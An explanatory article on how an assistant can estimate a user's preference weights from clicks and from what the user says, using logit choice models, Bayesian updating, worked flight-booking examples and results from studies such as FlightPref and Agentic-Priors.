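# Inferring what a user prefers from what they say and what they choose

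## The task: estimating a user's preference weights

Preference inference means using a person's behaviour to estimate how much they care about different properties of the things they choose between. Economists have used it since the 1970s to forecast, for example, how many commuters will take a new train line. Software assistants that book or buy things for someone face the same problem, but they have to learn about one person, often from only a handful of observations.

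Suppose a person looking for a flight sees two options, JetBlue at $300 and Delta at $200. They click the JetBlue flight and say "the JetBlue one, please". An assistant can easily book that flight, but next month the person may want it to choose a flight without asking them, from different airlines at different prices. To choose well, it needs to know why they picked this one. They may like JetBlue enough to pay more for it. They may like JetBlue and ignore prices because an employer is paying. Or they may not care about the airline and assume that a more expensive flight is better. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built their study around a case like this in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. They note that a model would guess from the chosen flight alone that the user may like expensive JetBlue flights. The user's wording makes the airline the more likely reason for the choice,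 but leaves open whether price matters to them.

Economists call a user's click a revealed preference and a user's sentence about what they want a stated preference. The mathematics for clicks came first and is simpler, and the mathematics for sentences uses parts of it.

### Features, weights and utility

A feature is a measurable property of an option, such as a flight's price or its number of stops. The preference weight on a feature is a number for how much one unit of it raises or lowers the option's value to the user. The option's total value, its utility, is the sum of each feature times its weight. With x_i for the features of option i and w for the weights, the utility is w·x_i. (Machine-learning researchers usually say "reward" where economists say "utility".)

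Two features are enough to describe the two flights. The first is 1 if the airline is JetBlue and 0 otherwise, and the second is the price in hundreds of dollars. The JetBlue flight, option A, then has the features (1, 3), and the Delta flight, option B, has (0, 2). Someone with a weight of 2 on JetBlue and −1 on price gets 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1 from A and −2 from B, so they prefer A. Both numbers are negative, but only the difference between them matters.

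Adding features up like this is an assumption that people's preferences can violate. It counts the tenth hundred dollars of a fare exactly as much as the first, and it can't represent a preference for JetBlue only on long flights. Adding a feature can handle such a case, but it also adds a weight to estimate. Lin and colleagues use the simple sum, with eight features for each flight and a user weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on each feature.

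### The logit choice model

If the assistant assumed that people always take the option with the highest utility, one careless click would rule out the right weights for good. The usual remedy is the logit choice model, under which a person picks better options more often but not always:

P(option i) = exp(β w·x_i) / Σ_j exp(β w·x_j)

The sum in the denominator runs over the choice set, the options the person could have picked on that occasion, so the probabilities add up to one. The economist Daniel McFadden developed the model in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) to study real decisions, and later won a Nobel prize for this work. AI researchers use the same formula and call it Boltzmann-rational choice.

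The consistency parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, the formula makes the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B equal to β times the difference in their utilities. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) applies this rule to the decisions of language models. If the utilities of two flights differ by 1, the person picks at random at β = 0, picks the better flight 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5, and approaches 100% as β grows without limit. The difference in utility matters just as much. At β = 1, the person picks the better flight only 52% of the time when the difference is 0.1, but 95% of the time when it is 3, so the model predicts mistakes mostly where they lose the person little utility.

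The randomness in a person's choices can be explained in two ways. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the economists' explanation, in which the person always takes the option that is best for them, but part of each option's value comes from things the observer cannot see. If those unseen parts vary independently from option to option and follow a Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the logit formula. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the same formula from a person who settles for an option that is good enough on average, and the lower the person's standard, the lower the β. The two explanations lead to different fixes for someone building an assistant. Recording legroom should raise β if a user's choices look erratic because legroom was missing from the data, but not if the user is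 just in a hurry.

### What a choice can and cannot fix

β and the weights enter the formula only as a product. A person with weights (2, −1) and β = 1 behaves exactly like a person with weights (4, −2) and β = 0.5, and no number of choices will show which of the two the assistant is dealing with. The same holds in more elaborate relatives of the model. *Nested logit* (2026) gives the general version for a model that sorts options into groups: multiply every scale by some constant, divide every weight by it, and all the probabilities stay as they were.

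So the modeller has to fix something by convention. Most set β to 1 and let the weights absorb the scale. The alternative, which Hess (2026) explains at length in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, is to fix the weight on price at −1 and estimate the scale, which puts the other weights in units of money. Hess's main point is that, for a single set of weights, these are one model in two notations and give identical predictions, though researchers keep treating them as rival models.

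The ratio of the weights is the same under any such convention. With weights of 2 on JetBlue and −1 on each hundred dollars of price, this person would pay up to $200 extra to fly with JetBlue. The unit of comparison can be something other than money. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) describes how research on school choice can fix the weight on distance at −1 and read the other weights as how far a student is willing to travel. The person does have to care about the unit, though. If someone's weight on price is zero, no surcharge would make them give up JetBlue, so the ratio is undefined.

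Ratios of weights don't show how consistently a person acts on their preferences. Two people who would both pay $200 extra for JetBlue can differ in this, and the size of the product βw captures the difference. To measure β by itself, one must first determine the utilities in some other way, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* shows. At β = 0, a person picks at random, so their choices reveal nothing about their weights, no matter how many one observes.

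Any utility that all the options share also cancels out of the formula. Adding 10 to the utility of every flight, for example, multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Economists therefore give one option, often "none of these", a utility of zero and measure the others against it. Similarly, a choice gives an assistant no information about a feature that is the same for every option. If both flights leave at seven in the morning, the user's click is no evidence of how they feel about early starts. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can reach its goal by going over a rug or around it. A person who prefers the route around the rug shows that they want the robot off the rug, but not how much they care about it reaching the goal.

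### Updating a belief about the weights

Since the assistant cannot see the weights, it holds a belief about them, which is a probability for each candidate set of weights. The prior is the belief before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the user had given weights, and for a click the logit model supplies it. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior, the belief after the evidence:

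P(w | choice) ∝ P(choice | w) × P(w)

The posterior after one booking then serves as the prior for the next.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same inference to sequences of actions, such as a driver's turns, where each action affects which options come next. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, route preferences learned from 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

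In the two-flight example, suppose that β = 1 and that the assistant considers four pairs of weights, each with a prior probability of 0.25. Option A is a JetBlue flight, unlike option B, and costs one unit ($100) more, so A's utility minus B's is the sum of the two weights. The user picks A.

| Hypothesis | Weights (JetBlue, price) | What the user is like | Utility of A minus B | Likelihood of picking A | Posterior |
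|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | (2, −1) | likes JetBlue, minds paying | 1 | 0.731 | 0.280 |
| H2 | (2, 0) | likes JetBlue, ignores price | 2 | 0.881 | 0.337 |
| H3 | (0, +1) | ignores airline, prefers dearer flights | 1 | 0.731 | 0.280 |
| H4 | (0, −1) | ignores airline, minds paying | −1 | 0.269 | 0.103 |

The four likelihoods add up to 2.612, and dividing each by that sum gives the posterior. The probability that the user likes JetBlue (H1 or H2) rises from 0.50 to 0.62, and the probability that they mind paying (H1 or H4) falls from 0.50 to 0.38. H4's probability falls the most, but H4 is still possible because at β = 1 a person who only wants to save money would take the more expensive flight about a quarter of the time.

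H1 and H3 were equally likely before the click and remain so after it, because the probability of the click depends only on the sum of the two weights, which is 1 for both. Showing the same two flights again would not distinguish H1 from H3. If the user chose A on 73% of a great many occasions, H2 and H4 would become very unlikely, but H1 and H3 would still be equally likely. Yet if the user were offered two JetBlue flights that differ by $100, H1 predicts that they would take the cheaper one 73% of the time, while H3 predicts that they would take the more expensive one just as often. An assistant that averages over the posterior gets a price weight of −0.10, smaller in size than the earlier −0.25, so it would still lean slightly towards the cheaper flight.

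H3 is implausible because hardly anyone prefers to pay more, but that knowledge has to come in through the prior. Suppose the assistant starts with 0.04 on H3 and 0.32 on each of the others. The posterior is then 0.371, 0.447, 0.046 and 0.136. After the click, H1 is still eight times as probable as H3. Lin and colleagues used a uniform prior because they had drawn their users' weights at random. They leave a more natural prior, in which people tend to like cheaper flights, to later work.

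When β rises to 5, the posterior becomes 0.332, 0.334, 0.332 and 0.002. The click nearly rules out H4, but it now barely favours H2 over H1 and H3, because a very reliable user would pick A under any of those three. As β approaches infinity, a choice becomes what Jeon and colleagues call a constraint. It rules out the weights under which another option would have been better and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

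*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that, under pure constraints, a reward of all zeros fits any behaviour, because every option ties for best and any choice is optimal. The logit model with a modest β largely avoids this problem. Zero weights would give the click on A a probability of 0.5, which is lower than under H1, H2 or H3, so the zero-weight hypothesis becomes less probable each time the user's choices show a pattern.

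Having more candidates adds arithmetic but doesn't change the method. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses four features (departure time, duration, stops and price) and five possible values for each weight, which gives at most 625 combinations. In each of five rounds, a simulated user with fixed weights picks the best of three flights, and an ideal assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Even this assistant sometimes recommends the wrong flight, presumably because several sets of weights are still plausible after a few picks.

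Gemma-2 9B, a small language model from Google, agreed with the ideal assistant at close to the chance rate of one in three. A version that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on the users' true favourites agreed 69% of the time, and a version fine-tuned on the ideal assistant's recommendations agreed 84% of the time. Training on the true favourites probably worked less well because nobody could have worked out the user's favourite in round one from the evidence, so this training rewards lucky guesses, while the ideal assistant recommends only what the evidence supports. The order of the user's picks made no significant difference to the two fine-tuned models, which is correct because likelihoods multiply to the same product in any order. Replacing three of the picks with random ones made both models worse.

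### Why words alone also fall short

People do not always describe themselves accurately, which is a reason to estimate a user's weights rather than simply accept what they say. In a survey about BART, the rail system of the San Francisco Bay Area, 15% of respondents said that they would use it. McFadden used a choice model to predict 6%, and the actual share was 6%, according to the textbook chapter *Estimating Demand*. This is a single case, and the respondents were forecasting their own behaviour, which is probably harder to do accurately than reporting their tastes.

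A more common problem is that people say very little. "The JetBlue one, please" is consistent with a weight of 0.5 on JetBlue as well as a weight of 5, and it doesn't show how much more JetBlue would have to cost before the user switched to Delta. The user may not be expressing a preference for JetBlue, since naming the airline is also the quickest way to identify that flight. The request also leaves most features unmentioned. Even longer messages can leave the weights uncertain. Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 messages from people playing a flight-booking game. In a single message, one player ruled out JetBlue, asked for Delta "if affordable" and complained about stops, but this doesn't show how many dollars the player would pay to avoid a stop. Players also tended to mention the same few striking features round after round, whereas each new choice gave evidence about all the features.

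A sentence is also something a person chooses, so one calculation can handle both kinds of evidence. Jeon and colleagues proposed in 2020 to treat every kind of feedback as a reward-rational choice, meaning one that roughly maximises the person's reward over some set of options. The modeller has to specify the options and translate each into behaviour whose reward can be computed. For a click, both steps are trivial. When someone switches a robot off, they choose between having it stop and letting it continue. When someone speaks, the options are the sentences they could have used. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stay put. Similarly, the user at the booking screen could have called flight A "the expensive one", and the fact that they didn't is evidence about their preferences. If the pieces of evidence are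 independent given the weights, their likelihoods multiply, and each kind of evidence can have its own β.

The inference depends on knowing the set of options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that when this set is implicit, the modeller may get it wrong and infer a worse reward. The click on JetBlue is evidence about Delta only if the user noticed the Delta flight, but an assistant can at least record which flights were on the screen. No such record exists of the sentences a person might have said, so the modeller has to list them and supply a speaker model, which is a guess at how people with different weights would choose among them.

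## Turning what a user says into evidence about the weights

An assistant can treat a user's sentence as a rough measurement of the weights, even without a model of why the user picked those words. The kind of sentence determines which weights it measures and how precisely.

| Kind of statement | Example | Weights it bears on | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | "Good job" | all features of what the assistant just did | direction of their total, not of any single weight |
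| Instruction | "Take the 9 a.m. one" | all features on which that option differs from the others | direction of the total difference, like a click |
| Description of taste | "I hate layovers" | the feature it names | direction, and a vague size |
| Trade-off | "I'd pay $50 to skip a stop" | the two features it compares | direction, and the ratio of the two weights |

If the assistant books the $300 JetBlue flight and the user says "good job", the user may have liked the airline, the price, or both. Praise also depends on what the user was expecting, which the assistant has to guess. A user with weights of 2 on JetBlue and −1 on price may praise that flight even though its utility is negative, because the Delta flight would have been worse. An instruction avoids this guesswork if the assistant knows which flights the user was considering, because the assistant can then treat the instruction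 as an ordinary choice in the logit model.

A user who says "I hate layovers" shows that their weight on stops is negative. A user who says they would pay $50 to skip a stop also gives the ratio of that weight to the weight on price, but not the size of either. If the weight on each hundred dollars is −1, the weight on each stop is −0.5, and if the price weight is −4, the stop weight is −2.

Some statements show what a user cares about but not which direction they prefer. Someone who says "check the departure times" cares about departure times, but may want to leave early or late. The statement still helps, because the assistant has fewer weights to estimate and can learn the direction from the user's choices. *Masked IRL* (2025) applies this idea to robots. A language model uses an instruction and a demonstration to mark which parts of the scene are relevant, and training then penalises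 any reward that changes with the other parts.

Comparative statements, such as telling a robot to move farther from the stove, give a direction relative to what the robot just did. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) also infers that the requested change would probably help the most, since the user could have asked for any change. The method therefore trains the reward to favour the requested change over changes described in other sentences, which treats the sentence as a deliberate choice by the speaker.

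### From praise and criticism to a belief about the weights

Most early systems accepted only one kind of statement. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) used one calculation to handle evaluations, instructions and descriptions. They tested it in a two-player game. In each round, a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot to one of four corners and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see the values, and could send any chat messages after each round. The features were the nine combinations of colour and shape, and the weights were their point values.

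The program first uses VADER, a standard sentiment tool, to rate how positive a message is from −1 to 1, then multiplies the rating by 30. "The light-blue squares are high valued" scores +13, and "I think Yellow is bad" scores −16.

The program then identifies what the sentiment is about. A classifier labels the message as an evaluation, an instruction or a description. For an evaluation, the relevant features are those of the objects the robot has just collected. For an instruction such as "Top left would have been better", they are those of the objects in that corner. For a description, they are the features the message names. The program stores them as a list of numbers, f, that add up to one.

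Finally, it updates a Gaussian belief, which gives a best guess for each weight and the uncertainty of that guess. The model assumes that the sentiment equals f·w plus random noise with a variance of 0.5. Each weight starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. After the message about light-blue squares, their weight has a mean of 12.7 and a standard deviation of 0.7. This one sentence leaves little uncertainty about the weight, but the mean is higher than the value of any object in the game. The overestimate does limited harm, since inflating every weight by the same factor wouldn't change which objects the robot collects.

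By contrast, if the robot has collected one object of each of two kinds, praise such as "good job" makes the average of their weights nearly certain but leaves the difference between them as uncertain as before. The click on the JetBlue flight had the same limitation.

Sumers and colleagues compared three learners. The "literal" one follows the steps above. The "pragmatic" one follows the same steps but also counts a neutral message such as "top left" as praise and, after each message, lowers the weights of all features the message didn't mention. The third is a small neural network that predicts the weights directly from the message and the collected objects. The researchers trained it on 388 rounds from an earlier experiment, in which 104 pairs of people played ten rounds each.

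They then paired each of 148 new teachers with one of the three learners. Over ten rounds, the literal learner averaged 34.7% of the best possible score, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners had averaged 44.3%, but unlike the programs, they had seen their scores after each round. The pragmatic learner's lead over the literal learner was statistically significant, so most of the improvement came from assumptions about what people leave unsaid. Those assumptions suit this game, where a teacher has little reason to mention objects that aren't worth collecting. For flights, the second rule would imply that a user who talks only about airlines dislikes legroom.

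The pragmatic learner's score also depended on the kind of statement. When the researchers gave it messages of only one kind, it scored 58.2% with descriptions, 50.4% with evaluations and 31.7% with instructions. Instructions probably did worst because each corner held five objects, so the learner credited several features at once. But people don't necessarily say what is most informative. Evaluations appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and instructions in 6%. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved.

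Language models have since made most of this work unnecessary. Sumers and colleagues labelled 685 messages by hand to train their classifier and wrote search patterns for the words people used for each colour. The neural network misread negative descriptions because its training data contained few of them. A current language model can tell what a sentence refers to and whether it is favourable without any of this preparation. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey, describes later systems that use a language model to turn feedback directly into changes to a robot's reward function.

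Others have questioned the fixed list of features. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), a thesis, has a language model propose possible goals in plain words, such as those of a grocery shopper, and applies Bayes' rule to that short list. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) makes the same case for goals that nobody defined in advance. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) objects to the sentiment score, because a single number loses most of what mixed feedback contains. Sumers and colleagues reduced this loss by splitting messages at punctuation marks, so that "great airline, terrible price" became two statements. Still, an assistant has to compare airline quality with price to decide whether a better airline is worth another $80, and weights are the simplest way to do that.

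### Words as the prior, choices as the likelihood

What a user says often comes before the choices that the assistant observes. It can then shape the prior, and the choices update it as before:

P(w | words, choices) ∝ P(choices | w) × P(w | words)

This assumes that the choices depend on the words only through the weights. Suppose the user says "I do care what I pay" before looking at the two flights, and the assistant therefore treats H1 and H4, the hypotheses under which the user minds paying, as nine times as probable as H2 and H3. The user then picks the JetBlue flight.

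| Hypothesis | Weights (JetBlue, price) | Prior after the sentence | Likelihood of the click | Posterior | Posterior from the click alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | (2, −1) | 0.45 | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.280 |
| H2 | (2, 0) | 0.05 | 0.881 | 0.083 | 0.337 |
| H3 | (0, +1) | 0.05 | 0.731 | 0.069 | 0.280 |
| H4 | (0, −1) | 0.45 | 0.269 | 0.228 | 0.103 |

The sentence separates H1 from H3, which the click alone could not do, and moves the average price weight from −0.10 to −0.78. It also raises the probability that the user likes JetBlue from 0.62 to 0.70, even though it never mentions the airline, because someone who minds paying and still takes the more expensive flight probably has a reason.

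The nine-to-one ratio is a guess, and the sentence gave only a direction. The assistant would have to turn words like "care" into numbers to tell a weight of −1 from one of −3.

### Why "very important" is not a number

Sumers and colleagues could multiply sentiment by 30 because they knew the range of values in their game and could try different factors. Preference weights generally have no such range, because the data determine only their relative sizes and the modeller chooses the scale.

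A survey of Swiss travellers shows how arbitrary the values of the weights are. Respondents chose between the train, their car and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground line. *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification* (Bierlaire, 2025) fixed the weight on cost at −1. A 2018 example from EPFL, Bierlaire's university, used the same data with a different convention and arrived at −0.357. The two versions fit the data equally well, to the last reported decimal. A language model that reads "cost is very important to me" could answer −1 or −0.357, and the sentence gives no basis for choosing between them.

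Using one convention for everybody doesn't fully solve the problem. Bierlaire let the consistency of choices differ between two groups of respondents and found it about four times as high in one as in the other. Two travellers who would pay the same amount to save an hour can therefore have weights that differ by a factor of four. Davis, Burton and Kragt's *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* gives examples of researchers who misread the weights in their published studies because they overlooked such effects.

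The ratios don't have this problem. Dividing Bierlaire's time weight by the cost weight gives about 63 Swiss francs (CHF) per hour. The Swiss Federal Office for Spatial Development calls this the value of travel time, the price people are willing to pay to save an hour of travel. A person or a language model can also answer a question about this price.

### Asking for trade-offs

*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) builds its method on such questions. An assistant with a new user has no choices to learn from, which is known as the cold-start problem. The usual solution is to borrow a prior from many other people's choices in the same task, but a new service has no such data. *Agentic-Priors* therefore asks a language model to guess the user's trade-offs from a description of the task and a short profile of the user, such as a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes in second class and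 pays her own fare. For the Swiss survey, the model guesses how many francs she would pay to save an hour, and how much extra she would pay for the train or the car over Swissmetro if time and cost were equal.

Suppose the model answers 30 CHF per hour. The survey records time in minutes, so saving a minute is worth 30/60 = 0.5 francs. If one franc has a weight of −1, one minute has a weight of −0.5. The method then rescales both features by how much they vary in the survey, so that weights on different features are comparable. If costs have a standard deviation of 100 francs and travel times one of 60 minutes (figures made up for this example), the result is

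w_cost = −1

w_time = −(30/60) × (60/100) = −0.3

One standard deviation of travel time is an hour, which is worth 30 francs, or 0.3 standard deviations of cost. The value of 63 francs per hour from Bierlaire's estimates would have given −0.63.

Arcanjo and colleagues set the weight on cost to −1 for every user by convention. This assumes that a traveller with these weights picks the cheaper of two otherwise identical trips 73% of the time when the costs differ by one standard deviation. Because the language model supplies the ratios between the weights, the units problem shrinks from one unknown number per feature to a single overall scale, which the convention sets.

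The weights of −1 and −0.3 become the centre of a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight. This leaves a 38% chance that the traveller would prefer a longer journey and a 16% chance that they would prefer to pay more. The prior is deliberately very wide so that a few real choices can outweigh the guess.

Some tasks have no usable prices. For example, the public data from a survey about credit cards disguise the actual fees and interest rates, so the language model instead rates each property from −100 to +100. These ratings have a less concrete basis than money.

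Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, with 100 people from each. Their main language model was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model. The table gives the percentage of choices that each prior predicted correctly before the assistant had seen any of the person's choices. The uninformed prior centres every weight on zero. The population prior comes from the user's profile and the choices of everyone else in the dataset, between 284 and 1,204 people.

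| Choice between | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, task and profile | Population prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity transport | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| Cars (US) | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Cars (China) | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
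| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

With the profile, the language model's prior beats the uninformed one by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, on the Swiss and London data, are somewhat inflated because the uninformed prior does worse there than picking at random, which would be right 35% and 25% of the time, respectively.

Most of the language model's accuracy comes from what it already knows about the task, such as that people dislike high prices and long journeys. Adding the profile lowered accuracy on four of the seven datasets, although the drop was statistically significant only for credit cards. The profile helped most in London, where it included whether the person had a driving licence and whether the household had a car.

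Arcanjo and colleagues also worked out how many people one would have to survey to get an equally good prior. It took between about 6 and 40 people when they measured by log-loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions. It took about 6 at most when they measured by accuracy, except on the beer dataset, where it took about 65. A company that can survey a few dozen customers would therefore do better to survey them.

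The results also allow a test of whether asking for trade-offs is better than asking for weights. *AutoElicit* (2024) asks a language model directly for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient. In Arcanjo and colleagues' comparison, it was more accurate than their method on the Swiss data, less accurate on three datasets and about equal on the other three. However, its log-loss was worse than the uninformed prior's on six of the seven datasets, while their method's was worse on only one. This is what one would expect if the language model often got the direction of a preference right but its size wrong. The comparison is imperfect because AutoElicit was designed for other kinds of statistical model and Arcanjo and colleagues had to write a new prompt for it.

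Asking for amounts of money doesn't guarantee sensible sizes either. Gemma-3-12B, an older model from Google, gave amounts so large that its log-loss on the Swiss and US car data was worse than the uninformed prior's.

### What happens as choices arrive

The advantage fades quickly. On the London, electric car and beer data, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after one observed choice. On the Swiss, US car and credit card data, a lead of 2 to 4 points remained after 6 to 12 choices.

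How fast the assistant learns depends on the width of the prior. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked a language model for a plausible range for each trade-off in the Swiss data, the ranges were so narrow that real choices hardly moved the estimate. Log-loss fell only from 0.883 to 0.842 over six choices, compared with 0.853 to 0.624 under the standard prior. They had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the assistant learned as quickly, and by then the prior's first predictions had become much worse. Asking eight times and using the spread of the answers didn't work either, because the model gave nearly the same answer each time, and the spread measures how repeatable the guess is rather than how accurate it is for that user.

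A population prior also records which weights vary most between people and which tend to be correlated, so a choice can give evidence about features it didn't directly test. When Arcanjo and colleagues kept the language model's guesses but took the spread from the population prior, accuracy on credit cards after 11 choices rose from 70.9% to 77.5%.

### Using the user's own words

In Agentic-Priors, the language model supplies the trade-offs and the user says nothing, although some profiles include survey answers about attitudes, such as whether a car's appearance matters to the person as a status symbol. But the method only needs an amount of money for each feature, and the arithmetic is the same whoever supplies it. If a traveller says "I'd pay 30 francs to save an hour", the same conversion gives the same −0.3. The assistant could then use the language model's guesses only for features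 the user hasn't mentioned. It would also have to decide whether a user's own figure should get a narrower prior than a guess from their age and income, which depends on how well people know their own weights.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built a prior from users' own statements and dealt with the units differently. About 900 people made 20 choices each, half of them between films and half between actions in moral dilemmas. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about their taste, such as "You aren't into action intensity". One group could confirm or remove each statement. Another could move each statement along a five-step scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

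Each step stands for a number. "Indifferent" is zero, and "like" and "love" are the 70th and 90th percentiles of how much the options differ on that feature. The program averages these numbers over all the choices, then rescales them so that their overall size matches that of the weights estimated from the person's choices alone. The words therefore determine only the relative sizes of the weights. The program then centres a Gaussian prior on the rescaled numbers and estimates the weights again from the same choices.

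For moral dilemmas, this raised accuracy on choices left out of the estimation by 4.5 percentage points among people who could confirm or remove statements, and by 2.3 points among those who used the scale. For films, the scale added 2.6 points, while confirming and removing made no significant difference. The gains depend on how much influence the words get. The researchers' settings during the experiment gave the words more influence, and with those settings neither version significantly improved predictions for films. As in Agentic-Priors, the words helped most when there were few choices to learn from.

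The two kinds of evidence overlap in this design, because the program derived each suggested statement from the choice the person had just made. If someone confirms every suggestion without thinking, they add no new information, but the program counts each choice twice. This may partly explain why confirming and removing suggestions did not help with films. The film group still clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used their feedback, so a user's approval of a preference profile is weak evidence that it will predict their choices.

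## Combining both sources with a model of how people speak

When a user says "the JetBlue one, please", they tell the assistant which flight to book and hint at why they want it. Before 2022, most methods that learned preferences from instructions used only the choice of flight. They translated the sentence into an option and then inferred the user's preference weights from that option, as if the user had clicked on it. They would have inferred the same weights if the user had called the same flight "the expensive one".

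Lin and colleagues also used the wording, assuming that a person who cares about airlines is more likely to mention the airline.

### The speaker model

The assistant needs the probability of each set of weights w, given a sentence s and the choice set C. Bayes' rule turns this into a question about the speaker:

P(w | s, C) ∝ P(s | w, C) × P(w)

Lin and colleagues' speaker model, P(s | w, C), is a mixture of two reasons for saying something:

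P(s | w, C) = α × P_point(s | w, C) + (1 − α) × P_taste(s | w)

With probability α, the user says whatever will get the right flight booked this time. Otherwise they describe their tastes, regardless of which flights are on the screen. Lin and colleagues call α the speaker's nearsightedness and set it to 0.5.

The assistant doesn't know which flight the user has in mind, so the pointing term adds up the possibilities:

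P_point(s | w, C) = Σ_i P(s | i, C) × P(i | w, C)

Here P(i | w, C) is the logit choice model, which gives the probability that a user with weights w wants flight i. P(s | i, C) is the probability that a user who wants to point to flight i says sentence s. The fewer JetBlue flights there are on the screen, the better "the JetBlue one" identifies the one the user wants. Lin and colleagues assume that speakers prefer sentences a listener would understand, so they make P(s | i, C) proportional to the probability that a listener who hears s will pick flight i.

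The mixture follows from a simple assumption about a user who has already settled on flight i. Such a user says s with probability

P(s | i, w, C) = α × P(s | i, C) + (1 − α) × P_taste(s | w)

Multiplying this by P(i | w, C) and summing over all flights gives the speaker model above. The taste term does not change because it is the same for every flight and the flight probabilities sum to one.

Two small neural networks supply the remaining numbers, both built on BERT, an early language model from Google. One, the "base listener", turns the sentence into a list of numbers and does the same for each flight. The more closely a flight's list matches the sentence's, the higher the probability it gives that flight. Lin and colleagues trained it on sentences paired with the speaker's best flight. On the test games, it picked the right flight out of three 74% of the time.

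The "base speaker" supplies P_taste by matching sentences with weights in the same way. To get a probability, it compares the sentence with others the user could have said. For these, Lin and colleagues used all the training sentences with at most eight words and no digits. Some sentences, such as "i like the flight that is $64", can't be predicted from the speaker's tastes. So during training they added a second model that predicts the sentence from the flight, and each sentence was explained mainly by whichever model predicted it better. The base speaker then learned mostly from sentences that describe tastes.

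### The FlightPref game

To test the model, Lin and colleagues created a game and dataset called FlightPref. They paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, one as a customer and the other as an assistant. The customer received eight random weights and pretended these were their own tastes. Four of the weights were for airlines, and the others were for price, number of stops, longest stop and time between arrival and a meeting. The data therefore show how people talk about preferences they were assigned.

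In each of six rounds, both players saw three new flights. The customer began by describing the one they wanted. In later rounds, the assistant could guess or ask for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and asking lost 20, so customers had a reason to say things that would still be useful in later rounds.

The models in the experiment were given the three flights and the sentence, and had to infer from the sentence which flight the customer wanted. Customers never clicked on a flight, so both kinds of evidence in this study come from the same words.

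The dataset has 2,568 sentences from 813 games. Lin and colleagues evaluated models on the 91 highest-scoring games, so the results are for pairs who communicated unusually well. After each round, they tested a model's average estimate of the weights on 1,000 random sets of three flights. Held-out accuracy is the share of these sets in which the same flight scores highest under the estimated and true weights. Random guessing would be 33% accurate.

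| What the model uses | Held-out accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Option only (α = 1) | 52.8 |
| Taste only (α = 0) | 57.8 |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1 |
| Whichever single source does better in that round | 62.9 |
| Two of the eight true weights | 51.5 |
| Three of the eight true weights | 60.2 |
| Four of the eight true weights | 64.7 |

Using both sources was significantly better than using either alone, but only 1.3 percentage points better than using the taste term alone. The combined model did about as well as a model given the exact values of three weights and no information about the other five.

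Modelling the speaker at all produced a larger gain. Lin and colleagues also tested two versions that predicted the weights directly from the sentence, without calculating how probable the sentence would be under each set of weights. These scored 53.6% and 52.7%.

### Why words help early and choices help later

After one round, we can learn more about a customer's preferences from what they said than from the option they chose. Very different sets of weights can lead to the same choice, but customers usually mention their most extreme weights, which determine many of their future choices.

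In one round, a customer's words gave evidence about price and stops, while the flight they wanted suggested that they liked to arrive long before the meeting. In later rounds, customers often repeated themselves, but each new choice still added evidence about all eight features. The combined model's lead over the option-only model therefore tended to shrink as the game went on, while its lead over the taste-only model tended to grow, becoming statistically significant only after five or more sentences.

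This is a small problem, with eight features and three flights. Lin and colleagues expect choices to help even more in complex problems, because people find it hard to put exact trade-offs into words.

### What a better combination could gain

The 62.9% in the table comes from an "oracle" that uses whichever single-source model is more accurate in each round. No real assistant could do this, because identifying the more accurate model requires the true weights. But the oracle's lead over the mixture is almost three times the mixture's lead over the taste-only model, so a fixed α of 0.5 misses much of the available improvement.

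The potential gain from the oracle is large because the models' relative performance varies so much from sentence to sentence. The taste-only model did better by 52 points on a long message that ruled out Delta and American and praised long stopovers. The option-only model did better by 37 points on "the cheaper the better". That sentence describes a taste about only one feature, but the flight it picks out is evidence about all eight.

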